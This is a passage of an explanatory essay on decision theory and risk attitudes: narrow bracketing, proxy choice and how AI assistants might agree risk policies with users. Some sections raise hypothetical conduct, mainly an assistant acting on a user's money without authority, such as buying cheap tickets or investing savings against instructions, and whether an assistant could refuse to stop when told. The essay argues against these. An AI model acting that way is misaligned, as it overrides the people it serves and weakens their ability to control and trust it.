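On this view, inconsistent choices aren't necessarily mistakes. Expected utility theory can show that a set of choices is inconsistent, but many different sets would be consistent, and the theory doesn't identify any one of them as the person's own. Sugden thinks private citizens are entitled to make choices one at a time without caring whether they are consistent. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he criticized economists for picturing people as rational agents trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain consistent and inconsistent choices by the same processes, such as what catches a person's attention, without assuming there is a rational agent inside.

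Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that most people have no complete set of preferences underlying their choices, but they do have real desires. A cafeteria customer wants food to be healthy, tasty and cheap, and works out a preference between two snacks only when choosing. The customer can get this wrong by their own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because they wrongly believe it contains meat has made a mistake, even if they had no underlying ranking of snacks.

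Thoma, following the economist Douglas Bernheim, would override a person's choice only if they misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to override. If the customer picks whichever snack is at eye level, chocolate or a banana, and misunderstands neither, there is no fact about which is better for them.

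This standard distinguishes between people who make the same choice about Samuelson's bet. Someone who turns down the hundred bets because they think the chance of losing money overall is one in four has misunderstood the offer. Someone who refuses a single bet without realizing that ninety-nine more are coming has arguably misunderstood it too. But a person who knows the odds and the number of bets, and says they would still rather not lose $100 today, hasn't made a factual mistake. For that person, it may be indeterminate whether taking the bets is better.

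Sugden doubts the test is workable, because it requires knowing how the person described the options to themselves. In many experiments, participants can read the exact probabilities and still choose as if they were different. The doubt is less serious for an assistant that can ask the person, although people don't always know why they chose as they did.

Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by their welfare. But where somebody has to decide, he considers "regularisation" defensible. The decision-maker turns a person's inconsistent choices into a consistent model and openly takes responsibility for the adjustments, without claiming to have found what the person truly wants. Sugden thinks this is the most consistent reading of what Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed, and that it might suit a financial adviser, whose client may reasonably expect consistent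 recommendations without having much idea of the underlying model. An assistant could likewise say honestly, "I added up your tickets for the year and treated them as one decision," but it usually doesn't know enough to say, "This is what you really want."

### Acting for someone else

People who choose for others face a version of this problem even when the other person's preferences are perfectly consistent. One medical treatment costs a patient two years of life for certain. Another has a 10 percent chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs nothing, for an average loss of 1.8 years. A patient who values every year equally could reasonably choose either. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma sorts the views about what a proxy should do into three:

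- **Permissive:** the proxy may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including its own.
- **Required:** the proxy must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever the patient's attitude is.
- **Deferential:** the proxy should use the patient's attitude, as far as it can find out what that is.

If the patient is cautious, a deferential proxy picks the first treatment and one required to be risk neutral picks the second.

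*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) applies these views to AI assistants and points out that deference can be ambiguous. An investor may dislike both short-term losses and the prospect of having too little at retirement. Avoiding every short-term loss makes the second outcome more likely, so an adviser has to choose which of the investor's preferences to defer to. An assistant faces the same choice with the person who refuses each bet but accepts the bundle. Rabin and Bazerman defend their view on deferential grounds, by appealing to what the person wants from all their decisions together, although it seems at first to be a required view.

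The strength of the case for deference depends partly on why people care about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser stakes all their retirement savings on an extremely risky bet. The bet pays off, and the client ends up slightly richer than a safer investment would have made them. The client has still lost something if they value avoiding the risk itself, but not if caution is only a means of getting money. Either way, the adviser may have wronged them by not asking first.

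A proxy has much less reason to copy a person's attitude to risk if that attitude is only a means to other ends. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical heads of lettuce, where a proxy could bring home the one on the right without disrespecting the shopper. It notes that a cautious person might even like a proxy to be more daring than they are. But it allows that caution may be part of someone's character, or a considered decision about how to live, and that overriding it is then harder to defend. Proxies who accept specific instructions also seem to take on a duty to follow them.

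Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish between assistants that serve as representatives and assistants that serve as tools. A representative stands in for the person in front of others, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, and has to act roughly as the person would. A tool only has to bring about a good result, and they count doctors and travel agents as tools. They think deference clearly suits representatives but are unsure what suits tools. One assistant may do both jobs, for example by comparing fares and then writing to a client to move a meeting.

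They also warn that what people say about imaginary choices doesn't reliably predict what they do. This is another reason to ask about the actual flights someone will take next year rather than a hundred hypothetical coin tosses.

### Declining extended warranties

Rabin and Bazerman report that extended warranties pay out about 20 percent of what customers pay for them, travel insurance about 40 percent, and car-rental insurance about 10 percent.

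Suppose a person buys a $50 warranty with every appliance, and each appliance has a 5 percent chance of needing a $200 repair. Twenty warranties cost $1,000, while the repairs would cost $200 on average. If breakdowns are independent, the repairs have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of costing more than the warranties.

Ordinary loss aversion doesn't explain these purchases, even with a narrow bracket. Compared with buying the warranty, declining it saves $50 nineteen times out of twenty and otherwise leaves the person $150 worse off. Anyone with a λ below about 6.3 should decline a single warranty. A buyer whose λ is 2.5 must think the chance of a breakdown is at least 12 percent, or want something besides money. The first explanation is likely enough. When one of the two authors asked a phone company's representative how often customers needed the repairs she was offering to insure, she said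 she didn't know, but that those who needed them were glad to have the insurance.

If the person has overestimated the chance of a breakdown, they have misunderstood the offer in the way Thoma's standard requires for overriding a choice. Risk neutrality, bundling and deference to the person's own aims all favor declining the warranties, so this is the easiest of the three cases. An assistant with general permission to handle purchases can decline them and explain why.

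Rabin and Bazerman argue against warranties even for households too poor to absorb a loss. Expensive insurance, they say, uses up savings that could cover any emergency, including an eviction notice or a doctor's bill. That is right over several years. But a household would have to decline four of these warranties to save enough for one repair, so the first few refusals are risky for a family with nothing in the bank.

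Someone may hear the odds of needing a warranty and still want one because they hate arranging repairs. They are then paying for convenience, and the assistant should buy the warranty if they think it's worth the price. It shouldn't keep bringing up the odds as though they hadn't understood them.

### Booking a tight connection

A ticket with a short connection saves $50, but there is an 8 percent chance that the traveler will miss the second flight and, after paying for a hotel and a new ticket, end up $250 worse off. The average gain is $26. If the traveler weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.5), a single ticket has a value of 46 − 50 = −4, so the traveler refuses it. Buying twenty such tickets in a year gains $520 on average, and if missed connections are independent, the chance of ending the year behind is about 7 percent.

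If only money mattered, the assistant should book the short connections. But the traveler's reluctance may have little to do with money. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Pat and Matt. Pat hates airport waits and missed flights as much as Matt does, but she arrives three hours early and he arrives one hour early. We could say they have different strategies for getting the same things. It seems just as natural to say that Pat would spend the shorter wait worrying, so catching the flight with minutes to spare would be a worse experience for her than catching it with plenty of time.

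The difference matters for bundling because worry doesn't cancel out across trips. Money saved in April and May makes up for a missed connection in March, but Pat worries on every trip, including those that go well. If she would pay $30 to avoid the worry each time, twenty tight connections bring her $600 worth of worry and gain her only $520. Adding up the trips doesn't strengthen the case for the cheap tickets. An assistant that only estimated a high λ from her bookings would miss this, since it would expect enough trips to outweigh her reluctance.

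For Matt, who doesn't mind, the assistant can book the cheap tickets, but it should leave some trips out. If he is flying to his sister's wedding, no amount of saved airfare would make up for arriving late. Trips to see clients are less clear. The assistant is only a tool for booking the flight, so if Matt is late, the client will draw conclusions about him, and he may want to decide for himself how much of that risk to run. Setting aside four of the twenty trips still leaves sixteen, with an average gain of $416.

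### Investing savings that must not fall

Here the person has $20,000 and has told the assistant that the balance must not fall. The assistant calculates that stocks would probably earn far more over time than a savings account, and that good months would usually make up for bad ones.

If the money is a deposit on a house that the person is buying next spring, the calculation is irrelevant. They will have to spend the money before the market recovers, so a fall of $4,000 might leave them unable to buy the house. Small savings elsewhere in the budget can't easily make up for that. The instruction makes sense given when they need the money, and it would look like narrow bracketing only to someone who ignored the date.

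If the money is for a retirement thirty years away, following the instruction may leave the person worse off. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing how three model portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | $10,000 would have become | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
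| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

The aggressive portfolio would have ended up more than twice as large as the conservative one. But even the conservative one lost 14 percent at its worst, so none of the three satisfies the instruction. A savings account might, if "must not fall" refers to dollars, but it would do less well if the person means what the money can buy. After thirty years of 3 percent inflation and no interest, $20,000 would buy what about $8,200 buys today.

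The assistant has good reason to say all this and to ask what the person meant, but not to buy the stocks first. A risk-neutral required view, applied without regard to what the person can afford to lose, would favor buying them, and a permissive view might allow it. But the person gave a specific instruction about specific money, and for a proxy that is close to decisive. Sugden's financial adviser likewise recommends a portfolio, but the client makes the investment.

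If the stocks did well, the person would be like the client whose adviser made the lucky bet. They would have more money, but they would also have good reason to find another assistant.

### When adding decisions together betrays the person

An assistant that judges a person's risky decisions together serves their preferences over their habits only if they care about the combined outcome and want the assistant to act on it. It fails them in any of the following situations.

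- **The refusal had a reason specific to that decision.** The person kept the deposit in cash because of the purchase date, and wanted the early flight because of the wedding. The assistant can usually take that decision out of the bundle and keep the rest.
- **Gains elsewhere can't make up for the loss.** This can be because the loss isn't a matter of money, because the person would need the money before the gains arrive, or because the cost comes with every decision, as Pat's worry does. The total then describes an exchange that the person can't actually make.
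- **The person would reject the bundle after seeing it.** In that case they have no second preference for the assistant to serve. They do need to see the actual distribution, including the rare large losses. A no based on a verbal description may only reflect bad guesses about the odds, like those of the students who turned down the 150 bets.
- **The person never gave the assistant the authority.** Permission to book flights isn't permission to change how much risk the traveler runs, and a calculation that they would probably agree doesn't replace asking. How an assistant should obtain that agreement is a separate problem.

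Lack of authority differs from the other situations because it can make the assistant's conduct wrong even when the bundle is a good one. Even if a year of unauthorized cheap tickets saved the traveler money overall, the traveler also wanted to be the one who decided, and would now have to check everything else the assistant does. Someone who thinks attitudes to risk are merely means might still say that the purchases harmed nobody. The objection to acting without authority is mild for small, reversible purchases, and a person may reasonably waive it in advance.

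### When deference costs the person what they want

An assistant can also fail people by copying each of their refusals. The traveler with twenty refundable tickets gives up $320 in an average year, or $9,600 over thirty years, and the buyer of twenty warranties gives up $800. If they would have preferred the bundle and would gladly have let the assistant act on it, the assistant has followed their behavior rather than their wishes.

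The failure may get worse as the assistant learns. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious investor who approves of every safe investment an AI makes, so the AI learns to make only safe ones. The investor sincerely gives each investment a good rating but never rates their combined result, and retires with too little money.

Some philosophers think a proxy who doesn't know what the person wants should err on the side of caution. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to arrive late because of the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts only the harm of exposing people to losses. They argue that a client whose adviser was too timid has also lost the chance of a better return, and they see no reason why that should matter much less.

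The seatbelt example is persuasive because an injury is much worse than a delay. With plane tickets, a wasted $200 and a missed saving of $200 are the same size, and the main difference is that the traveler notices only the first. An assistant told to buy refundable tickets should keep buying them, but it can also report once a year what they cost, what the cheaper tickets would have cost with the same cancellations, and how much worse a bad year could have been.

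## Adding up one person's decisions or those of all users

The traveler takes twenty trips a year, but the company that runs the assistant may book millions. If the company buys nonrefundable tickets whenever they save money on average, its users as a group will almost certainly come out ahead. But someone who flies only once still has a 10 percent chance of wasting $200, and other users' savings won't cover that loss.

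In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. It could act for an individual, either its user or the person whose job it has taken over. It could also act for a designer or regulator who controls the behavior of many such agents. Thoma argues that the individual's viewpoint calls for a different attitude to risk than the designer's or regulator's.

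### The rescue center and the changing lanes

In Thoma's example, an automated rescue center has one team to send to one of two fatal accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, for an average of 1.5. Thoma assumes that all lives count equally and that the accidents don't differ in any other way, yet thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first. The case for that choice is even stronger if the chance of saving three is only 34 percent, although the average, 1.02, is still slightly more than one.

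Suppose a designer has to set one rule for a hundred independent choices of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 with the risky rule at less than 0.5 percent, and thinks the safe rule is unreasonably cautious at that scale.

This is Samuelson's bet with lives in place of money. Compared with the certain rescue, the risky one gains two lives or loses one, so the chance of doing worse over a hundred rescues is again about 1 in 2,300. In the 34 percent version, the risky rule would still do worse than the safe one about 46 percent of the time over a hundred choices, and it would take more than 33,000 choices to bring that below 0.5 percent.

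Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, though, staying kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7 percent.

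Samuelson's colleague gave conflicting answers himself, but the cautious coordinator and the risk-neutral designer are different people with different decisions to make, so neither is being inconsistent. The designer's rule also doesn't change the outcomes or the odds of any single rescue, so a cautious coordinator has no reason of their own to welcome it.

Thoma adds in a footnote that people who face a risky choice very often may have their own reason to be risk neutral about it. The traveler with twenty flights is roughly in that position, since those flights can be considered together without adding anyone else's. Someone who flies once a year has a sharper conflict with the company.

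### A million users with one bet each

Suppose a million users each take one of Samuelson's bets, and the tosses are independent. Together they gain $50 million on average, with a standard deviation of only $150,000, so the company can predict the average gain per user to within a dollar. It can predict almost as well how many users will lose $100 each, which is about half a million.

| | Average gain per person | Chance of an overall loss | Chance that a given person loses |
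|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one bet | $50 | 50% | 50% |
| One person, a hundred bets | $5,000 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| A million people, one bet each | $50 | Practically zero | 50% |
| A million people, a hundred bets each | $5,000 | Practically zero | 0.04% |

Someone who takes a hundred bets gets the wins as well as the losses, but when a million people take one bet each, about half of them get only a loss. A user with a λ of 2.5 values the bet at −25, however many other people take it. If every user has that λ, the company would see a nearly certain total gain of about $50 million from bets they would all refuse.

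In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson defends taking the group's viewpoint in a similar case. A physician can treat 100 patients, and the treatment gives each an even chance of losing one unit of wellbeing or gaining two. Treating them all raises total wellbeing by 50 units on average, with only a 0.04 percent chance of lowering it. Stefánsson thinks that even a moderately loss-averse decision-maker should treat them all, although about half the patients will end up worse off.

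The answer depends on whether the decision-maker applies loss aversion to the total or to each patient. Stefánsson uses a λ of 3, which means that losses count three times as much as equal gains. If the decision-maker applies this weighting to the total, it hardly matters, because the total almost never falls, and the treatment is worth about +50. If they apply it to each patient, each gamble is worth −0.5 and all hundred are worth −50.

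Stefánsson applies it to the total because a planner who gave extra weight to each person's losses might reject redistribution from rich to poor, even when it raised total wellbeing. That is a good reason for a government, but it applies less well to a company placing bets for its users, because the losers are random and someone who can barely pay the rent is as likely to lose as anyone else. Stefánsson also grants that some people would refuse the treatment, such as those who always put the worst-off person first.

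### Pooling the gains

The company could share out the winnings. If each winner pays $150 into a fund and each loser takes $150 out, everyone finishes about $50 ahead. Samuelson recommended subdividing risks in this way, and someone with a λ of 2.5 would gladly join a pool of only a hundred users.

Users who care only about not losing money would accept less. The company could take $100 from each winner to refund each loser, leaving half the users $100 ahead and the other half where they started.

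A fund could do the same for plane tickets. Suppose each traveler pays the company about $222, the company buys a $200 nonrefundable ticket, and the fund refunds the $222 if the traveler cancels. If travelers cancel one trip in ten, the fund breaks even. The company is then selling refundable tickets for about $222, while the airline charges $240.

The fund could still fail. People who cancel often would be the most eager to join, and once members canceled more than one trip in six, the company would have to charge more than $240. It would also need reserves for an event like a pandemic, which could cancel most of the trips at once.

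Without a fund, the company can say only that the winners could have compensated the losers, which doesn't help a user who lost $100. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage." A fund that pools gains and losses can satisfy this principle. A company can also satisfy it by taking a hundred such bets for each user, if the users agree, since only about 440 people in a million would then lose money overall. Taking one bet for each user without compensating those who lose is much harder to defend.

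### Prior agreement

Nobody can share out lives, but people might agree to the risky rescue rule before they know who will need rescuing. Suppose four people will be in danger, one at the first accident and three at the second, and none of them knows which accident they will be in. Under the safe rule, each has a 25 percent chance of being saved. Under the risky rule, each has a 75 percent chance of being at the second accident and then a 50 percent chance of surviving it, or 37.5 percent overall.

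A cautious person and a daring one would both prefer the 37.5 percent, because each either lives or dies and there is no safer middle outcome to choose. The risky rule therefore offers everyone a better chance of their own survival, which is better than offering only a higher total. This assumes that each person is equally likely to be any of the four. Someone who often drives alone on empty roads is more likely to be the single victim at the first accident, and might object.

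Agreeing to the money bet in advance, however, still leaves each user with an even chance of losing $100, so only users with a λ below 2 would agree.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes a dispute about such cases among contractualists, philosophers who think that rules must be justifiable to each person who lives under them. Some ask whether each person's gamble was justifiable beforehand, and others ask whether each person's actual outcome is justifiable. On the first view, it isn't clear whether the company has to respect every user's attitude to risk. The philosopher Tobey Scharding thinks that would be unworkable and proposes allowing public risks that the average attitude in the population would accept. If the average λ is 1.955, as in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, this test would narrowly allow Samuelson's bet for everybody, but an average of 2.05 would rule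 it out for everybody.

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) asks how rational people would want to share out benefits if they didn't know their position in society. Buchak thinks they should be cautious and give extra weight to the people who end up worst off. The calculation is the same as for one person's gamble, except that shares of the population replace probabilities. If the million users start out equally well off, and the rule squares the share of people who end up at or above a given level, their bets are worth −25 per person, the same value that squaring probabilities gave a single bet. The company should therefore refuse, even though it knows almost exactly what the total will be. Adding up everyone's outcomes leads to risk neutrality only if the company doesn't mind how the gains and losses are distributed.

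*Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that, when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's method can recommend choices that rational people would all reject, and even choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

### Responsibility, neutrality and coordination

Thoma thinks it is unfair for an agent to make choices that are justifiable only from the company's viewpoint if the law or public opinion holds users responsible for what the agent does. German law, for example, makes individual users liable for damage caused by their cars' parking sensors. By the same argument, if designers let cautious users set the rules and more people die as a result, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the total number of deaths.

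One argument for making companies responsible is that luck can determine whose car harms someone. Two people can own identical self-driving cars, and only one of the cars may ever meet a stumbling pedestrian. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of such cars should share responsibility for the harm. Thoma notes that making the company responsible would also keep responsibility from depending on luck, and would be a reason to adopt the company's viewpoint.

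Many writers say that users and designers share responsibility. Thoma replies that this doesn't settle which decision to analyze. Before users and designers can negotiate a rule, they have to know whether they are discussing one rescue or a hundred. Responsibility is simpler in one respect with the traveler's tickets, because whoever pays for the wasted ticket already bears the loss.

Neutrality is a reason to defer to the user's own attitude to risk. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and a company or government that has to treat them fairly shouldn't impose one answer without a good reason when it can let them choose their own settings. In a seminar talk also called *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma says "it shouldn't be Google that's deciding these things."

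The talk also warns that calling the company's rule paternalistic assumes the decision belonged to the user, which is the point in dispute. This warning matters for self-driving cars, whose mistakes can kill other people, but much less when the assistant is spending the user's own money and nobody else stands to lose.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a handful of developers could end up making choices that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they have no such power over a company.

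The best argument for central control is the need for coordination when one agent's choice affects others. If every driver can set a car to protect its own passengers first, everyone may end up less safe than if all the cars followed a less selfish rule. Cars that coordinate their driving can also prevent traffic jams. Users have their own reasons to accept a common rule in these cases, so the two viewpoints largely lead to the same conclusion.

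Something similar could happen with assistants that compete for apartments or concert tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that many risk-seeking agents might push up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike, much as a careful driver has to speed up when everyone else is speeding. But one traveler's nonrefundable ticket has almost no effect on anyone else's trip, so the company has no reason to choose the fare for the sake of coordination. Thoma made the choices in the rescue and driving examples independent in the same way so that coordination couldn't resolve them.

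In a short article on the same dilemma, Thoma says that the right answer isn't obvious and may vary with the context. When only the user bears the risk, the user's viewpoint is more convincing unless the company shares out the results. The company's viewpoint is more convincing for a rescue service, where a common rule can improve everyone's chances.

### When the user's attitude is unknown

A company that wants to defer to its users' attitudes to risk still needs a default for users whose attitudes it doesn't know. Buchak proposes choosing as though such a user had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, then switching to the user's own attitude once it is known. Thoma calls this an attractive principle for designers who can't offer individual settings.

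Suppose reasonable values of λ run from 1 to 3. Under Buchak's principle, the company would refuse a single Samuelson bet for every user whose λ it doesn't know. This would spare someone with a λ of 3 a bet they value at −50, but deny someone with a λ of 1 a bet they value at +50. It would make little difference to someone with the average λ of 1.955, who values the bet at only about +2.

The company can't avoid both mistakes, so it has to decide which is worse. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. One misses 10 percent of infected patients and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones, while the other misses 1 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent. A doctor who thinks untreated disease is worse than unnecessary treatment should pick the test that misses fewer infections. With money, it is less obvious which mistake is worse, and the researchers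 point out that a developer who decides it is unwanted risks is already being cautious on the user's behalf.

A cautious default also doesn't determine how many decisions to consider together. At a λ of 3, one nonrefundable ticket has a value of −24, but twenty have a combined value of about +250. So even an assistant that assumes the most cautious attitude in this range could recommend the cheaper, nonrefundable fare to a frequent flier. It should still recommend the refundable fare to somebody taking a single trip, however many other customers the company has.

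### How much the developer controls

Clatterbuck and colleagues list several designs that fall between copying each user and treating everyone alike. The table runs from least to most developer control and shows what each design might do for the traveler who has always bought refundable tickets.

| Design | How it sets the attitude to risk | What it might do for the traveler |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Copies the user | Buys the refundable fare |
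| Deference with limits | Copies the user, except for unreasonable attitudes | Buys the refundable fare, but won't gamble the rent money |
| Adjustable default | Starts from the developer's setting and moves partway toward the user's | Starts with the cheap fare and grows more cautious |
| Group setting | Uses what is common among similar people | Buys whatever similar travelers usually buy |
| Menu | Lets the user pick from several fixed attitudes | Buys the refundable fare if the traveler picks the cautious assistant |
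| Setting by type of decision | Fixes one attitude for each kind of decision | Buys the cheap fare, but is careful with savings |
| One fixed profile | Uses a single attitude for everyone and everything | Buys the cheap fare, and takes the same attitude to savings |

The group setting is a weak substitute for asking the user, because the company would be guessing from other people's choices. Limits make more sense when a user's attitude to risk endangers others. For example, a car shouldn't risk a crash to get its driver to work on time, even if the driver is willing to.

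Developers who train an agent to maximize the average score of its outcomes build in risk neutrality, and Thoma argues that in doing so they tacitly adopt the company's viewpoint. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that most of the newest language models they tested were close to risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, so a user's choice of provider can already change the attitude to risk they get, even if they don't know it.

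Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend publishing each assistant's track record so that users can compare them. For a travel assistant, they suggest including the share of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of what users paid. The spread is particularly useful to someone who flies once a year. That traveler needs to know that the bolder assistant saves an average of $16 a ticket, but also that one user in ten lost $200.

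## Agreeing on a risk policy and keeping to it

A person can understand the odds of Samuelson's hundred bets and prefer taking them all to taking none, yet refuse every one if they arrive one at a time. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, argues that a rational person with these preferences would refuse them all, even after thinking about the long run.

### A game between successive selves

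Stefánsson's argument starts from a limit on what anybody can decide. A person can accept today's bet and intend to accept tomorrow's, but tomorrow they will still be able to say no. He therefore treats Samuelson's colleague as a hundred successive selves, each of whom controls one bet and knows how the earlier ones turned out. He assumes that they all have the same preferences:

- A self that expects no later bets to go ahead refuses its own, whatever has happened so far.
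- A self that expects enough later bets to go ahead accepts its own.

The hundredth self has no bets after it, so it refuses. The ninety-ninth foresees this, so its own bet is in effect the last, and it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier self, back to the first.

Under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, one toss is worth −$25, two together −$12.50 and three together about $9.40. If a person decides on three tosses one at a time, the third self compares −$25 with nothing and refuses. The second would accept if it could count on the third to accept, because two tosses are less bad than one. But the third will refuse, so the second also compares −$25 with nothing and refuses, and the first does the same. The person therefore misses a package they value at about $9.40. With a hundred tosses, they miss one they value at about $4,155.

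Stefánsson compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people sharing a pasture each do what is best for themselves and together ruin it. The last self is in a prisoner's dilemma, since it does better by refusing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer a hundred acceptances to a hundred refusals. The first self is not, since it would accept if it trusted the others to accept, and refuses only because it expects them to refuse. The selves end up refusing even though none of them is weak-willed or changes its mind.

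The argument works only if the last self would refuse at every level of wealth it might have reached, and some loss-averse people wouldn't. Someone with a λ of 2.5 who keeps counting gains and losses from where they started accepts a second toss whether they won or lost the first. Knowing this, they also accept the first toss, without needing a commitment. But if they start counting afresh after each toss, they refuse the last one and therefore all the earlier ones. So whether a person needs help keeping to a plan can depend on the point from which they count gains and losses.

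### Resolute choice

Some philosophers reply that the colleague should make a resolute choice, Edward McClennen's term for carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. A resolute person who decides to take all hundred bets takes the hundredth too, although by then they would rather not, so they get the full set without paying anyone to hold them to the plan. Wilkinson calls the principle somewhat controversial, but thinks one of its advantages is that people can take more risk when they know a choice will recur.

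Stefánsson has two answers. He thinks it can never be rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time, though he doesn't try to prove this in the paper. He also argues that the reply implies too much. If the colleague should be resolute in a game against his later selves, whose choices he can't control, then two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma should also be resolute and cooperate. McClennen and David Gauthier accepted that conclusion, but most people tempted by resolute choice would not.

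The second answer is weaker than it looks. Stefánsson grants that a person's relationship to their later selves may differ from their relationship to strangers, but says the difference is irrelevant because one party cannot choose for the other in either case. A defender of resolute choice could reply that a later self, unlike a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma, is carrying out its own plan, made for its own reasons. Stefánsson allows something close to this in a footnote, saying that people may count past intentions as part of their options, so that "accept" becomes "do what I said I would do." If that makes them want to accept the last bet, accepting it no longer goes against their preferences, but they also no longer have the preferences that create the problem.

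### How far an assistant could bind someone

For everyone else, Stefánsson suggests two solutions. The colleague could turn the series into a single decision about all hundred bets, or he could remove his option to refuse later, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. He should be willing to pay to do either.

An assistant can get approval for a year's purchases and not ask again, so the person makes one decision instead of twenty. But if they can withdraw the approval at any moment, they can still refuse each later purchase. In Stefánsson's game, the person would cancel just before the last bet. They would foresee this and cancel before the previous bet, and so on back to the first, so the approval would achieve nothing.

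A small commitment is enough to prevent this. Suppose the person can cancel at any time, but cancelling takes effect only after one more toss. With one toss left, the person can't avoid it. With two left, the choice is between one more toss, worth −25, and two, worth −12.50, so the person carries on. The reason to continue is even stronger when more tosses remain, so all hundred take place. For the traveler's nonrefundable tickets, with a λ of 2.5 and each decision measured from where the traveler then stands, it would be enough if cancelling took effect only after two more tickets.

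People disagree about whether an assistant should ever refuse to stop, even for two tickets. The traveler may have agreed to the policy in January as protection against second thoughts, and may get none of the benefit without that protection. But if they say stop in March, they may have learned something new, such as a diagnosis, and they will be the one paying for the tickets. The assistant often can't tell a second thought from new information. It may also have made an error that the traveler has just noticed.

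With plane tickets, the traveler should be able to stop the assistant at once. If they withdraw their approval, they lose an average of $320 a year, which is a modest price for ensuring that the assistant never spends their money after they have told it not to. A notice period shouldn't be the default, but a person who knows they will waver can ask for one in advance, and then the assistant has a reason to honor it.

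### Risk policies

A standing rule can have some of the same effect without taking away anyone's options. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo traced excessive caution to narrow bracketing, which they described as a tendency to treat each problem as unique. A person with a risk policy corrects for this by deciding a whole class of cases in advance.

Kahneman recommended such policies to a wider audience in his 2011 book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. LitCharts' study guide to the book gives two examples: never buy extended warranties, and always take the highest possible deductible (the part of an insurance claim that the customer pays). Each rule will sometimes cost money, and when it does, Kahneman offered the saying "you win a few, you lose a few." According to reading notes on the site Margin Notes, the saying applies only if the risks are independent,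 the losses don't threaten the person's total wealth, and the chance of winning each time isn't tiny.

Kahneman also applied the idea to companies. In McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, a coauthor recalls their advice to judge a project by what it adds to the risk of the whole portfolio. The same test is useful when a person considers adding a new kind of decision to a policy.

The spending limits that OpenAI plans for its agents aren't yet risk policies, because they cap what a person spends without specifying how much of that money the person is willing to lose. A $4,000 budget for flights, for example, would allow either twenty nonrefundable tickets or sixteen refundable ones.

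### Reaching an agreement

The traveler and the assistant can settle a policy in six steps.

1. The assistant shows what the whole year could add up to, including the worst years and their causes. It should use the real decisions and probabilities, and mark which of the probabilities are guesses.
2. It asks for a decision on that distribution. Saying nothing, or having clicked through a general permission months ago, doesn't count as a yes.
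3. They fix which decisions the policy covers, the largest amount at stake in any one of them, and the total loss at which the policy ends.
4. They list the exclusions, such as trips that already look doubtful.
5. They agree on what should make the assistant ask again. A change in the odds is a good reason, and so is a loss that might have the same cause as the next one.
6. They agree on how the assistant will report and how the traveler can stop it. Stopping should be at least as easy as starting.

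People's willingness to delegate is a reasonable guide for the third step. The survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people favored more automation of a task if they trusted the AI, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they worried about losing a source of fulfillment. Someone who enjoys planning trips may want to leave flights out, even if the arithmetic favors including them.

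The second step is hard because people aren't good at describing how they feel about risk. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They gave each person's choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, then compared each copy's predictions with the person's own decisions on 13 new pairs. The copy given the choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the copy given the instructions 71 percent. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When participants had to choose between the two agents, they did no better than chance at picking the one that suited them.

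The gap of three points is small, but it suggests that an assistant should let the traveler choose between a few possible years as well as ask for a written rule. Past purchases are a poor substitute, because they record how the traveler judged single tickets. Ellis and Huang found that when choices and instructions conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. If an assistant has both the new policy and ten years of receipts for refundable fares, the ticket it buys could depend on which company's model it runs on, so the policy should state that it overrides the receipts.

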